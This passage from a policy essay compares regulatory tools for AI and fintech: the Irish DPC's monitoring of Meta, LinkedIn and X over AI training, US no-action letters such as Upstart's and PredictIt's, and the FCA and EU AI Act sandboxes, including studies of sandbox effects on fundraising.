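The judgment also changed the plans of Hamburg's data protection authority, which supervises Meta locally in Germany. According to Pesch's two sources, the authority's head told the court that he had serious concerns about whether the training complied with the GDPR and would start an urgent procedure to stop it in Germany. On 27 May he dropped the plan, citing the judgment and the need for a consistent European stance.

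The reliance here was close to circular. The judges gave weight to the DPC, which had reached no conclusion, and Hamburg then deferred to the judges, whose review had been cursory. None of them had made a full finding on whether the training was lawful, but by the end no authority was trying to stop Meta. This is a serious drawback of an ambiguous statement from a lead authority, since other bodies are under pressure to agree with that authority and may settle on a position it has not taken.

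Waiting for the monitoring to finish could also hurt Meta's opponents. In June 2025 a Dutch foundation, SOMI, asked a court in Schleswig-Holstein to halt the training. The judges dismissed the application in August for lack of urgency, because SOMI had known of the plan since Meta's announcement on 14 April. Anyone who had waited until October for Meta's report would have had an even weaker case for an interim injunction in that court.

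### What became of the October report

The next annual report from the Data Protection Commission (DPC), *Annual Report 2025*, does not record that Meta delivered its evaluation. According to the supervision chapter, the evaluation is due "once a training run with EU/EEA data has been completed". The DPC does not explain the change or estimate when the run will end.

There may be a good reason for the new timetable, since a filter that removes personal details is easier to evaluate once the model exists. But the timetable depends on Meta's own engineering schedule, and by the time the DPC sees the evaluation, Meta will already have trained the model on the data. Pesch notes that users who object at that point can stop only future use of their information.

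The DPC can get such reports on time. Meta started using facial recognition in the EU in March 2025 to detect scam advertisements that misuse the faces of public figures. The DPC received Meta's evaluation in August and later passed it to other European authorities. The DPC has told the public nothing about its contents except that Meta reported positive feedback from some public figures and their teams.

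The annual report also states, as the May statement did not, that "as with all its engagements" the DPC has not approved Meta's use of personal data for training or found it compliant. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) had used nearly the same words on 7 November 2025. That statement is also more exact than the one on Meta in two ways. LinkedIn had to report within five months of starting training, however long the training lasted. And the DPC said that LinkedIn's changes had addressed its concerns well enough that further intervention was "not considered necessary at present". For a company, this is nearly as useful as approval, though "at present" leaves the DPC free to change its mind.

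In April 2025 the DPC announced a formal inquiry into X, formerly Twitter, over its use of European users' data to train generative AI models. The DPC was monitoring Meta for the same general practice, but its list of new inquiries for 2025 includes none into Meta's or LinkedIn's training.

At a conference in May 2026, Dale Sunderland, one of the three data protection commissioners, gave a reason for treating X differently. The Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime 'challenging'* (2026) reports him as saying that companies had accepted the DPC's recommendations "for the most part" and that the DPC had gone to court where they had not, as with X's model training. He was explaining the court action, but the same reason probably applies to the inquiry, which concerns the same practice. Meta and LinkedIn had also told the DPC about their plans months before they intended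 to start. According to Pesch, many X users only learned that X was training on their posts by default when another user's post about it went viral.

If Sunderland's explanation is right, whether the DPC monitors a company or opens an inquiry depends heavily on how the company responds to advice. Developers can therefore make an inquiry less likely by consulting early and accepting most recommendations. But a decision to monitor is weak evidence that a company is complying with the law, since the DPC may have monitored Meta because it cooperated, and cooperative companies can still break the GDPR.

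### How the DPC supervises AI

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) defines supervision as monitoring and consulting on compliance separately from its other tools, such as complaints and inquiries. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, which the DPC published in September 2026, describes this work as voluntary and compares it to a regulatory sandbox, mainly because the DPC tries to influence products before they launch.

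OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks such as booking a restaurant table for a user, is a typical case. OpenAI told the DPC about it in February 2025. The DPC read OpenAI's risk assessment and asked for a demonstration of how the system worked behind the scenes, to see the safeguards OpenAI had described. It then recommended clearer information for users. OpenAI rewrote part of a help page, linked to it from the introductory screens and added a notice advising people to keep an eye on the agent. The product launched in the EU in July, and the DPC promised to continue monitoring it. The annual report's account of the case mentions no change to what the agent could do.

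The DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, from companies including Google, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and Deepseek. Most of these engagements led to recommendations (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, reports that AI accounts for 25% of the DPC's engagement with companies, mostly on generative products. The DPC started 200 of its 352 engagements with multinational technology companies in 2025, on AI and other subjects.

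The DPC made recommendations on "the majority" of the 180 products, and companies accepted them "for the most part", but these phrases leave unclear how often supervision changed a product. Depending on whether each phrase means just over half or nearly all, the DPC might have changed anywhere from little more than a quarter of the products to nearly all of them. This range is rough because one product can attract many recommendations and a company may accept only the easy ones. In an entry for an international privacy award, the Data Protection Commission (2025) counted 97 recommendations to companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta for improvements before processing began, but the count doesn't show how much each one mattered.

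Many of them concerned what companies tell people. Transparency came up in 72% of the supervision function's decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Better notices have some value, because people can't object to training they have never heard of, but notices don't change the system itself. LinkedIn went further by reducing the range of personal data it would use, shortening the period it would take data from, adding protections for users under 18, and filtering out content from some pages and groups, including trade union content.

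### The statement of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) took a much firmer line on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf and may need access to email or private messages to do so. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) disclosed that several companies had planned to train models on data extracted from private message services through such tools. The DPC called this a serious intrusion that "is not compliant with the GDPR". It said the companies had given "clear commitments" not to do it, and that it would take further action where necessary.

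The DPC was more guarded about special category data, the GDPR's term for sensitive information such as health records. It told the companies that they may not train on such data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR". That condition applies to all personal data, so it gave them almost no guidance. Several companies promised not to use special category data for training. The DPC said that its engagement on this and other issues continues and that it will "monitor the situation closely".

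The law may explain part of the contrast. People who write to a friend have usually never heard of the friend's AI agent and have no practical way to object, so the DPC could condemn training on private messages with few qualifications. But the GDPR allows some uses of special category data, such as when people have published the information themselves, an exception the Cologne judges had relied on. A flat prohibition would therefore have been easy to challenge. Still, the DPC could have said which uses it considers lawful instead of choosing to monitor.

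The DPC's statement on private messages is still not a formal decision. The DPC fined nobody and made no finding against a named company, and a court could disagree with its reading of the law. But a company that ignored the statement could hardly call the breach an innocent mistake, and would have a weaker case for a smaller fine.

The trade publication Telecompaper reported the news as a pledge in *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI*, and noted that the companies were unnamed. This makes the pledge hard for users to rely on. In September 2025, for example, Meta told users that it did not train on their private messages unless someone in the chat chose to share them with its AI. The DPC's wording seems broad enough to cover messages shared this way, but users can't tell whether Meta made a commitment.

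### Which wording changed conduct

| Statement | View on whether the practice is lawful | Report required | Approval denied | What companies had already changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO on Meta, September 2024 | None | None announced | Yes | Simpler objections and a longer period in which to make them |
| DPC on Meta, May 2025 | None | October 2025, later the end of a training run | Not until the annual report | Notices, objection forms, filters |
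| DPC on LinkedIn, November 2025 | None | Within five months of starting | Yes | Less data, filters, protection for under-18s |
| DPC on private messages, December 2026 | Unlawful | None announced | Not needed | Several companies dropped the plan |
| DPC on special category data, December 2026 | Lawful only if it complies with the GDPR | None announced | No | Several companies promised not to use it |

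In every row, the companies had changed their plans before the regulator published its statement. The changes followed requests to pause, specific recommendations and, for private messages, a clear view that the practice was unlawful. The promise to monitor came afterwards, and there is little public evidence that it changed anything further. The largest concession, dropping a whole category of training data, followed the plainest statement of the law. One case can't prove that the statement caused the concession, because the companies may also have feared how users would react to the plan.

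Monitoring may still make companies keep their promises. A company that knows the regulator will ask for an evaluation has a reason to keep its objection form working. If this effect exists, outsiders can't easily observe it, because it consists of things companies didn't do.

The regulators' own accounts are also unreliable on what caused the changes. The ICO said Meta paused in June 2024 at the ICO's request, and the DPC says Meta agreed to the DPC's request. The Open Rights Group credits noyb's complaints. Kroet reported another explanation, "regulatory unpredictability". These pressures all came within a few weeks, so nobody can separate their effects without seeing Meta's internal discussions.

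It is just as hard to tell how much a company gave up, because the DPC describes the changes to companies' original plans but rarely publishes those plans in full. A company that expects to bargain has a reason to ask for more data than it needs and then drop part of the request. The DPC also concludes from its own cases that early engagement with the regulator works best, but it does not compare those cases with similar products it never reviewed.

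Outsiders can't easily check whether the companies kept their promises. The ICO could check whether websites were respecting cookie choices by testing the top 1,000, but nobody can inspect a training set that way. Researchers have extracted pieces of training data from finished models, but failing to find someone's messages in a model doesn't show that the developer left them out. The DPC could make checking easier by publishing Meta's evaluation when it arrives and naming the companies that made commitments in December.

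## No-action letters: written promises not to enforce

A firm that wants more than a promise to monitor can describe its plans to some American regulators and ask for a no-action letter.

### How a firm gets a letter

At the SEC, the US securities regulator, a firm's lawyers start the process by writing to one of the staff's divisions. They set out the facts, name the rule that worries them and argue that staff should not object. The SEC encourages applicants to research the law first and include what they find. If staff grant the request, they reply in writing and the SEC publishes the reply. According to the SEC, staff sometimes let other firms rely on the reply if their circumstances are "substantially similar".

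In November 2026, lawyers for Molecule sent the SEC such a request. Molecule's system lets people support scientific projects through digital tokens and later gain equity in those projects, so the sellers may have to register the tokens as securities. Staff replied the following week that they would not recommend enforcement. The reply, quoted in *SEC staff gives Molecule no-action relief for scientific research tokens* (Wynn, 2026), covers only two registration requirements and applies only if the seller offers the tokens "in the manner and under the circumstances described in your letter". The seller relies on the legal opinion of Molecule's lawyers, but the staff does not rely on that opinion and did not rule that it is right.

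### Who can still take the firm to court

SEC staff only advise the commissioners, who can sue even if the staff have issued a no-action letter. Investors can also sue, and judges do not have to agree with the staff. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability*, a student article in the Michigan Law Review, cites a federal appeals court that described no-action letters as "only informal views of the staff". Other agencies and the states can also act under the laws they enforce.

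The value of a no-action letter depends on how much of the firm's legal risk comes from the agency that wrote it. Suppose a firm faces a 10% chance of a $50 million penalty from the agency and a 5% chance of losing $100 million in private lawsuits. Each risk has an expected cost of $5 million. A letter that cuts the chance of a penalty to 1% saves the firm $4.5 million on average but does not reduce the risk from lawsuits. The letter might make lawsuits more likely, since potential plaintiffs can learn from the published request which rule the firm was worried about.

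### Withdrawing a letter

Agencies rarely withdraw no-action letters, but one withdrawal led to an important court case. In 2014 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, gave a no-action letter to PredictIt, a platform where people trade on election outcomes. PredictIt had to remain small, not-for-profit and academic, with no more than 5,000 traders in each contract. In 2022 CFTC staff withdrew the letter and ordered PredictIt to close its markets. They said it had broken the letter's terms but didn't specify which ones.

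People connected with PredictIt sued. In *Clarke v. CFTC* (2023), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that judges could review the withdrawal and that it was probably arbitrary. It ordered a preliminary injunction to keep the platform open during the case. Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators* explains that the judges treated the letter as equivalent to a licence, partly because the CFTC's rules allow recipients to "rely" on such letters. Judge James Ho agreed with the outcome but said he knew of no other circuit that had treated a no-action letter or its withdrawal as reviewable, and that some had held the opposite, Courthouse News reported.

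*The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability* argues that the Fifth Circuit was wrong because a no-action letter is an exercise of prosecutorial discretion, which American courts generally do not review under *Heckler v. Chaney*. That argument works better for granting a letter than for withdrawing PredictIt's, because *Heckler* concerned an agency that had declined to act, while the CFTC had told a business to shut its markets.

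The ruling gives firms some protection from unexplained withdrawals, but it may also make letters harder to get. Lawyers told Bloomberg Law, in *SEC, CFTC Come Under Fire for Letters Blessing Company Actions*, that financial regulators might respond to litigation by changing how they issue letters. If an agency tells firms they can rely on a letter, judges have a reason to hold the agency to that promise, so its lawyers may prefer to promise less.

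### The letters to Upstart

The main AI case concerns Upstart, an American company whose machine-learning model helps banks decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate. The model considers education and work history as well as credit scores and income. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex and other characteristics. At the time, the regulation under the Act also covered disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. A model can have this effect without using race as an input, because education and employment are correlated with race. Upstart said it could not be certain how much analysis would rule out an unjustified disparate impact, according to FindKnowDo's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter to Lending Platform's AI-Driven Underwriting Model*.

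In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the ECOA against many lenders, issued its first no-action letter, to Upstart. The bureau wrote in *Supporting consumer-friendly innovation* that its staff had "no present intent" to recommend action under the ECOA over the model. The letter ran for three years and required Upstart to report lending and compliance data regularly. The CFPB could revoke it at any time and for any reason, according to Mondaq's *CFPB issues no-action letter to alternative credit lending platform*.

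CFPB staff said only that they did not currently plan to recommend a case, and the CFPB cautioned that it was not endorsing any particular variables or modelling techniques. Dave Girouard, Upstart's chief executive, nevertheless told Future Nexus that the letter "validates" the use of AI in lending and showed that it could be done within fair lending laws.

In 2019 the CFPB published results from the arrangement, based on a comparison Upstart had run itself. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, and the average interest rate for approved borrowers was 16% lower. The figures suggest that the model widened access to credit, but they can't show that it treated groups fairly. Suppose a traditional model approves 40% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, and a new model approves 52% and 26%. Both groups' approval rates rise by 30%, but the gap between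 them grows from 20 to 26 percentage points.

The CFPB renewed the letter on 30 November 2020 for another 36 months and strengthened its promise. The bureau itself, not just its staff, promised not to bring discrimination cases under the ECOA over the model while the letter was in force. The promise also covered the bureau's powers over unfair, deceptive and abusive practices. In return, Upstart had to test the model periodically for accuracy and adverse effects on different groups, look for less discriminatory alternatives that met its business needs, and continue comparing access to credit. It also had to notify the CFPB before making significant changes.

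Around the same time, several nonprofits objected to the model's use of educational data, and Upstart agreed to an independent monitor. The monitor found "statistically and practically significant" disparities in approvals that disadvantaged Black applicants, according to the CFPB's *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025). Such disparities may be lawful if the lender can justify them. The monitor and Upstart could not agree on how to assess whether the model complied with the ECOA, and the monitor ended the relationship.

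### A fixed letter for a changing model

A no-action letter works best when the facts stay the same. For example, in June 2025, SEC staff gave one to BirchBioMed, a company that wanted to stop filing reports with the SEC but did not meet one technical requirement. Today's General Counsel's *Staff No-Action Letter Highlights Renewed Focus On SEC Regulation A* (2025) reported that the company had already returned all its investors' money, a fact that was not going to change.

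According to the CFPB, Upstart gave notice on 13 April 2022 that it planned to add many more variables to its model. The bureau asked for more time to review them. Upstart then asked to shorten the letter's term from 36 months to 18, so that it would expire on 30 May. According to Orrick's *CFPB grants financial services company's request to end no action letter* (2022), the company wanted to keep the model accurate during a period of significant economic change. The CFPB treated Upstart's request as one to terminate the letter, which it did on 8 June.

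The termination order explains why the review would have been slow. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022) quotes the bureau as saying that it "has not endorsed Upstart's model" and had not done the analysis needed to decide whether the model complied with the ECOA. Because the public might mistake the letter for an endorsement, the CFPB thought it would have to examine the model and any changes to it more rigorously to keep the letter in force responsibly.

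Upstart's decision suggests that it valued quick updates more than protection from CFPB enforcement. But that protection may already have lost some of its value. In May 2022 the CFPB had called its no-action programme ineffective, as Banking Dive reported, so Upstart had little reason to expect a renewal. The termination also reduced the CFPB's oversight, since Upstart could now change the model without the agency's review.

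### Evidence that firms and courts rely on letters

Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, interviewed 135 people in government, industry and elsewhere about how they used agency guidance. He found that firms could rely on SEC letters in practice, even though the letters gave them weak legal protection. Firms valued a letter highly because they could treat it as a promise that the division's staff would not take the transaction to the Commission. Interviews are good evidence of what experienced lawyers believe, but they don't measure how often the SEC sues firms that hold letters. SEC staff have withdrawn only a very small proportion of letters, which is consistent with what Parrillo heard.

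Letters also influence people who never asked for one. According to *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability*, some securities lawyers treat published letters as a source of law, and certain complex areas of securities regulation have become almost entirely matters of staff interpretation. In *Judicial Reliance on Regulatory Interpretations in SEC No-Action Letters* (1998), Nagy found that judges often deferred to the letters' legal interpretations without analysing the rules for themselves, and argued that this deference was unwarranted. Firms should be wary of counting on such deference today, because the Supreme Court has since cut back the deference that judges owe even to an agency's official interpretations.

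How much a letter helps a firm in the market is less clear. The CFPB observed that Upstart became a leader in its field after the 2017 letter, although other companies had similar models. Upstart's shares began trading on 16 December 2020, about two weeks after the renewal, and its partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021. But Upstart might have grown quickly without the letter, and the CFPB did not compare it with similar lenders in a way that could test this. There is better evidence that people mistook the letter for approval, since Girouard did so publicly.

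### Criticisms of the letters

Critics have long complained that staff make law through letters without the procedures that Congress requires for rules. ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended in 1970 that the SEC turn the policies behind certain letters into rules wherever feasible. Otherwise, it suggested publishing rules on illustrative cases, with reasons. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which often challenges agencies in court, has argued that staff letters can effectively bind private parties, for instance when they contradict an agency's earlier position without explanation.

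Defenders can reply that a letter covers only whether staff will recommend enforcement, and that rulemaking is too slow to answer every unusual question. That defense is convincing for BirchBioMed's missed technicality, but less so when a whole industry follows a letter, because staff have then in effect set a general policy without giving the people it harms a chance to comment.

Critics also say that letters favour firms that can afford good lawyers, because an applicant has to identify the legal problem, research it and present its facts persuasively. Publication reduces this advantage somewhat, since a smaller firm with similar facts may be able to rely on a letter that a larger one paid for. But this works poorly for machine-learning models. Two lenders' models may use the same education data but weight it differently and produce different disparities, and neither lender can see inside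 the other's model.

The CFPB tried to address these problems in January 2025 with a new policy on no-action letters. The agency promised to publish applications for 60 days of public comment, invite applicants' competitors to apply, and never issue a letter to just one firm on a topic. Recipients could not advertise their letters. The CFPB would also generally reject applications submitted by its former lawyers as outside counsel, because they might use their connections to get special treatment.

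These conditions would have made letters fairer but less attractive to companies. A company would have had to pay for an application and reveal its plans, and its competitors would then have received the same relief. An agency that wants firms to raise difficult questions early may have to give them some advantage for doing so.

### SEC and CFPB policy since 2025

The CFPB's new policy lasted four months. Rohit Chopra, the director who issued it, left office soon afterwards, and his successor's team withdrew it on 12 May 2025 along with dozens of other guidance documents. The CFPB's notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". The new leadership said it would issue only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, and that less guidance was needed because it was cutting back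 enforcement.

Under the January policy, future recipients could "reasonably rely" on the commitments in their letters. In the May notice, the CFPB argued that reliance on the withdrawn guidance did not require the agency to keep it, partly because people understand that guidance is generally not binding. The two positions are compatible because the notice withdrew the policy for issuing letters without revoking any particular letter. Still, a firm that had spent the months between January and May preparing an application would have lost its work.

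The CFPB has also changed the rule that worried Upstart. A final rule of April 2026 removed the test for discriminatory effects from the regulation and stated that the ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *Regulations and policy*. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to NASCUS's *CFPB Rule Summaries*. A lender with a model like Upstart's therefore has little reason to ask the current CFPB for protection from disparate-impact claims. It may still face claims under state law, and a court could read the federal statute differently.

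The SEC has issued several no-action letters to cryptocurrency companies over the past year, but it has largely stopped reviewing one of the most familiar kinds of request. American companies must sometimes put shareholders' proposals to a vote at their annual meetings, and they used to ask SEC staff whether they could leave a proposal out. In November 2025 staff stopped giving their views on nearly all such requests for the coming season. They still offered to write that they would not object, relying only on a statement from the company or its lawyers that it had a reasonable basis for excluding the proposal. Such a letter gave almost no evidence of what staff thought, because they had not examined the argument.

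On 14 August 2026 the staff stopped answering these requests altogether, as the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026) announced. Staff said they wanted to concentrate on reviewing companies' filings and that enough guidance already existed. Companies now have to rely on their own lawyers, and shareholders who disagree have to go to court, according to Fenwick's *SEC to Discontinue Responding to Rule 14a-8 No-Action Requests* (2026). A company can no longer infer anything about its own case from silence, because staff have said they will not answer anyone.

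### What a letter for a frontier model would have to specify

A no-action letter for a frontier model would have to cite a law that the regulator can enforce. For example, a developer might ask California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, whether a new kind of safety test satisfies the developer's published framework. Asking to be excused from testing models before release would be pointless if no law required such testing.

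The CFPB's 2025 policy is a usable template. Its letters would have identified the recipient and the exact aspects of the product they covered, recorded the facts the recipient had presented, and expired after two years. Recipients would have had to report material changes and signs that the product was not performing as expected. If a recipient changed the product so that it no longer fitted the description, the letter would have lapsed automatically unless the CFPB approved an amendment. The CFPB also promised not to penalise past conduct after terminating a letter, except in cases such as bad-faith breaches that had harmed consumers.

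Describing the product would be the hardest part. A developer can precisely identify a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. But what the model can do also depends on the instructions, software tools and computing power available to it, so the letter would need to cover these too. It would also need to cover who can use the model, its safeguards, which tests the developer ran, and how hard the developer tried to bring out dangerous abilities. The times below are rough estimates.

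| Fact in the letter | What would make it out of date | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Someone finds better instructions or tools for the same model | Days or weeks |
| How well its safeguards work | Users find a way round them, or the developer adjusts them | Days or weeks |
| What the model can access, and who can use it | The developer connects it to new software or offers it to new customers | Weeks or months |
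| The model's weights | The developer trains a new version | Months |
| The law and the developer's identity | A new statute or a merger | Usually years |

The facts that matter most for safety would probably go out of date first. This could happen without any change to the weights, so a letter that lapsed only when the developer released a new version could stay in force after those facts had changed. But if every change ended the letter, the developer would soon have to choose, as Upstart did, between keeping its protection and updating its product. Under the 2025 policy, the CFPB expected to decide on amendments within 30 days of receiving a complete application, which is slow for a company that changes its safeguards every week.

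A regulator could instead let the developer update the model freely as long as the model scored below set limits on tests for dangerous abilities and its safeguards withstood an agreed attack. The developer would have to repeat the tests at fixed intervals and after any serious incident, and the regulator would suspend the letter if the developer missed a test or the model exceeded a limit. The US Food and Drug Administration already does something similar for medical devices that use AI, by letting their makers get planned changes authorised in advance.

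The regulator and developer would first have to agree on the tests, which Upstart and its monitor failed to do for a lending model with a much narrower purpose. The tests would also need updating as researchers found new dangers. Publishing the application for comment, as the CFPB planned, would let outside experts challenge the tests, but the developer would have to withhold details that could help an attacker. The regulator would therefore need staff who could judge the confidential parts. Without such staff, it would rely on the developer's description of its own model, much as the CFPB relied on Upstart's figures.

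## Sandboxes: supervised testing and what firms infer from admission

A regulatory sandbox suits a changing AI model better than a no-action letter does, because the regulator watches as the firm changes the product. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, announced the first sandbox in 2015. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) counts 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021.

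### How the FCA's sandbox works

A firm applies by submitting a description of its product and a test plan that sets objectives, limits and criteria for success. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, an initial check takes two to three weeks, and a panel of senior officials then takes eight to twelve weeks to decide. Firms that fail the initial check get no detailed feedback and cannot appeal. An admitted firm gets a case officer and about four weeks to prepare. It then usually tests the product with a limited number of customers for around six months.

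The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* call for sufficient safeguards to protect customers. With an automated financial adviser, for example, a human adviser might check each recommendation before the customer sees it, and the firm might set money aside to compensate customers for any losses.

The sandbox does not exempt firms from the rules. A firm that needs authorisation must still get it, though the FCA can grant a restricted version that covers only the agreed test. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* also lists several tools for dealing with rules that are unclear or obstructive.

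| Tool | What the firm gets | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Informal steer | An early view of how the rules may apply | The firm follows it at its own risk, and the FCA can change its mind |
| Individual guidance | The FCA's interpretation of its rules for this test | A court may interpret the rules differently |
| Waiver or modification | Relief from an overly difficult FCA rule | The FCA cannot waive national or international law |
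| No enforcement action letter | A promise of no disciplinary action over the test | It ends with the test, and the firm stays liable to customers |

The FCA issues the letter only where it cannot give individual guidance or a waiver and thinks the circumstances of the test justify one.

After the test, the firm has three months to submit a final report. A firm with restricted authorisation must also ask the FCA to lift the restrictions before it can offer the product more widely.

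### What admission certifies

Admission means that a panel of officials found the proposal innovative, expected it to benefit consumers and thought the firm was ready to test it. It does not mean that the product is safe, works as described or complies with the law. The panel decides before the test produces any evidence. The FCA tells firms to avoid "applications seeking endorsement rather than regulatory engagement".

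Before the sandbox opened, the trade publication Professional Adviser told readers that firms could test their ideas "without fear the regulator could later pursue them" if consumers suffered. Only the no enforcement action letter comes close to this protection, and admission does not guarantee one. A report by the consultancy Deloitte, based on interviews and quoted by Hellmann and colleagues, found that acceptance made firms more credible to investors and customers, even though the FCA insisted that it did not "pick winners". The FCA does give people some reason to see admission as a sign of quality, because it selects firms partly on the quality of their ideas and publishes the names of those it accepts.

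### Why investors gave more money to admitted firms

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, tested whether admission helped firms raise money. Most of the team worked at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. Because the FCA had admitted 118 firms in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019, the economists could compare firms that had entered with firms that would enter later. Removing large companies and firms with missing data left a main sample of 56 firms. They also matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location, business status and the chief executive's gender.

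After a firm entered the sandbox, its chance of raising money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the average of 6.1%. Firms also raised about 15% more capital, or $700,000 at the average deal size. The matched comparison gave nearly the same results.

These two figures are hard to reconcile. If the chance of a deal rises by half and deals stay the same size, the average amount raised should also rise by half. The 15% comes from a regression on the logarithm of one plus the amount raised, a common way to include quarters in which a firm raised nothing. But when most quarters are zeros, the result depends on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars, so it can't be read as a percentage. The higher chance of raising money is the more reliable finding.

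Even that finding may partly reflect when firms apply. The FCA admits firms that are ready to test with real customers, and such firms are probably also looking for money. The economists found no sign that firms were raising more money before they entered, and a firm's group was mostly unrelated to its age, location or other recorded characteristics. But they had no measure of readiness. A comparison with applicants the panel narrowly rejected would have been more convincing.

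Investors might have taken admission as a sign of quality, or expected the case officer's help to reduce the firm's legal costs and uncertainty. The timing favours the first explanation. The effect was strongest in the first two quarters after entry, when most firms would still have been preparing or testing, so investors were probably not responding to test results. It was also stronger for young and small firms, which investors tend to know least about.

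The main evidence for reduced legal uncertainty is that firms gained less from entry if their chief executive had a background in law or finance. These executives presumably needed less help with the rules, but investors may also have trusted them already, so the result also fits the explanation that investors treated admission as an endorsement. The increase in American investors fits both explanations too, because these investors probably know less about both British start-ups and British law. The study is better evidence for endorsement than for legal clarity, but it can't separate the two because a firm gets the case officer and the publicity at about the same time.

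Hellmann and colleagues doubt that entry itself made a difference. They compared 38 sandbox firms with 38 similar firms and found that the sandbox firms were about five percentage points more likely to raise money in a given quarter, but that their chance of doing so did not detectably increase after entry. They concluded that the sandbox mainly attracts or selects better firms. But their sample is small. They estimate that the chance of raising money fell by 1.4 percentage points after entry, and their figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. That range includes the 3.1-point rise found in the other study, so the two studies differ less in their results than in their conclusions.

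Admission may also be a signal to competitors. Hellmann and colleagues found that more start-ups appeared in an industry two to three quarters after one of its firms entered the sandbox. Founders may have inferred that the FCA would accept a similar business, but the industry may already have been about to grow.

### What nobody measured

Neither study shows whether customers were better off, because neither measured complaints, customers' losses or compensation. Cornelli and colleagues say that the sandbox was too new to evaluate its effects on consumers or financial stability. The later version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), adds that entry improved firms' survival rates and increased patenting, but a firm can survive by overcharging its customers. Hellmann and colleagues measured assets, liabilities, staff and fundraising.

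Dardykina (2025), in *Is There Enough Sand in the Sandbox?*, objects that the EU plans to use sandboxes for AI although nobody has seriously tried to evaluate how well they work. This criticism is too harsh on the British research into funding but fair about consumer protection. The FCA is well placed to study consumer protection because every sandbox firm must send it a final report. It could compare complaints and losses for products tested in the sandbox with those for similar products that were not.

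### The FCA's approach to AI

The FCA supervises AI in finance mainly under existing rules. The Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives accountable for their part of the business. The FCA also runs the Supercharged Sandbox, which gives firms data and computing power for experiments, and AI Live Testing, which supports firms that want to use AI in real markets. The FCA (2026) reported a 49% annual rise in applications to two older services, the Regulatory Sandbox and Innovation Pathways, the latter for firms that are not ready to test. The rise could mean that firms value the help, the credibility or both.

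In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for taking a risky "wait and see" approach. They also called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, which would bring them under the financial regulators' direct oversight.

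*Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (Wiles, 2026) reports that all three authorities rejected the criticism in April. The FCA replied that its rules on conduct, governance and consumer protection already covered AI, and pointed to its supervision, sandboxes and live testing. *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026) adds that the FCA cited extensive talks with industry over the previous year. The Treasury was still gathering evidence on the critical third parties and expected to make its first decisions in 2026.

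The FCA was right that it had not been silent, since it had explained in 2024 how its rules applied to AI. But its reply described its activities and gave little evidence of results. According to the FCA's *AI Live Testing* (2025), an evaluation of the live testing scheme is due only in the first quarter of 2027. Existing rules also leave firms with hard questions, since a bank cannot tell from a duty to deliver good outcomes how many errors a chatbot may make before the bank has to withdraw it.

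The FCA has since partly answered the committee. It published the Mills Review, its study of AI in retail finance, which made seven recommendations. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) says that the FCA will review the boundary of what it regulates but leave the Consumer Duty and the senior managers' regime unchanged. In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn partly from live testing and the Supercharged Sandbox. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) describes it as help in applying the existing framework. Such examples let firms outside a sandbox learn from those inside, but a firm whose system is unlike any of the examples still has to judge for itself.

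### Sandboxes under the EU AI Act

The AI Act goes further than the FCA by writing protection from fines into law. Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox, which it may set up jointly with other countries. If a company keeps to the test plan it agreed with the national authority, meets the plan's conditions, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities may not fine the company for breaching the Act. The protection extends to other laws, such as the GDPR, only if the authorities responsible for those laws actively helped supervise the test and gave guidance on compliance.

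The company remains liable for damage its test causes to others. Suppose a recruitment tool in a sandbox unfairly rejects disabled applicants. If the company followed the plan and the guidance, the authority could not fine it under the Act, but the applicants could still sue for discrimination. The authority can suspend the test if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot adequately reduce.

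At the end, the company receives an exit report, which it can use as evidence that its system meets the Act's requirements. Assessors must take it into account positively. This is more than the FCA promises, but the company still has to go through the assessment.

Member states originally had until August 2026 to open their sandboxes. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that also delayed other parts of the Act, extended the deadline to August 2027. Until a country opens a sandbox, its developers cannot get this protection at home.

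### Whether a sandbox needs legal uncertainty

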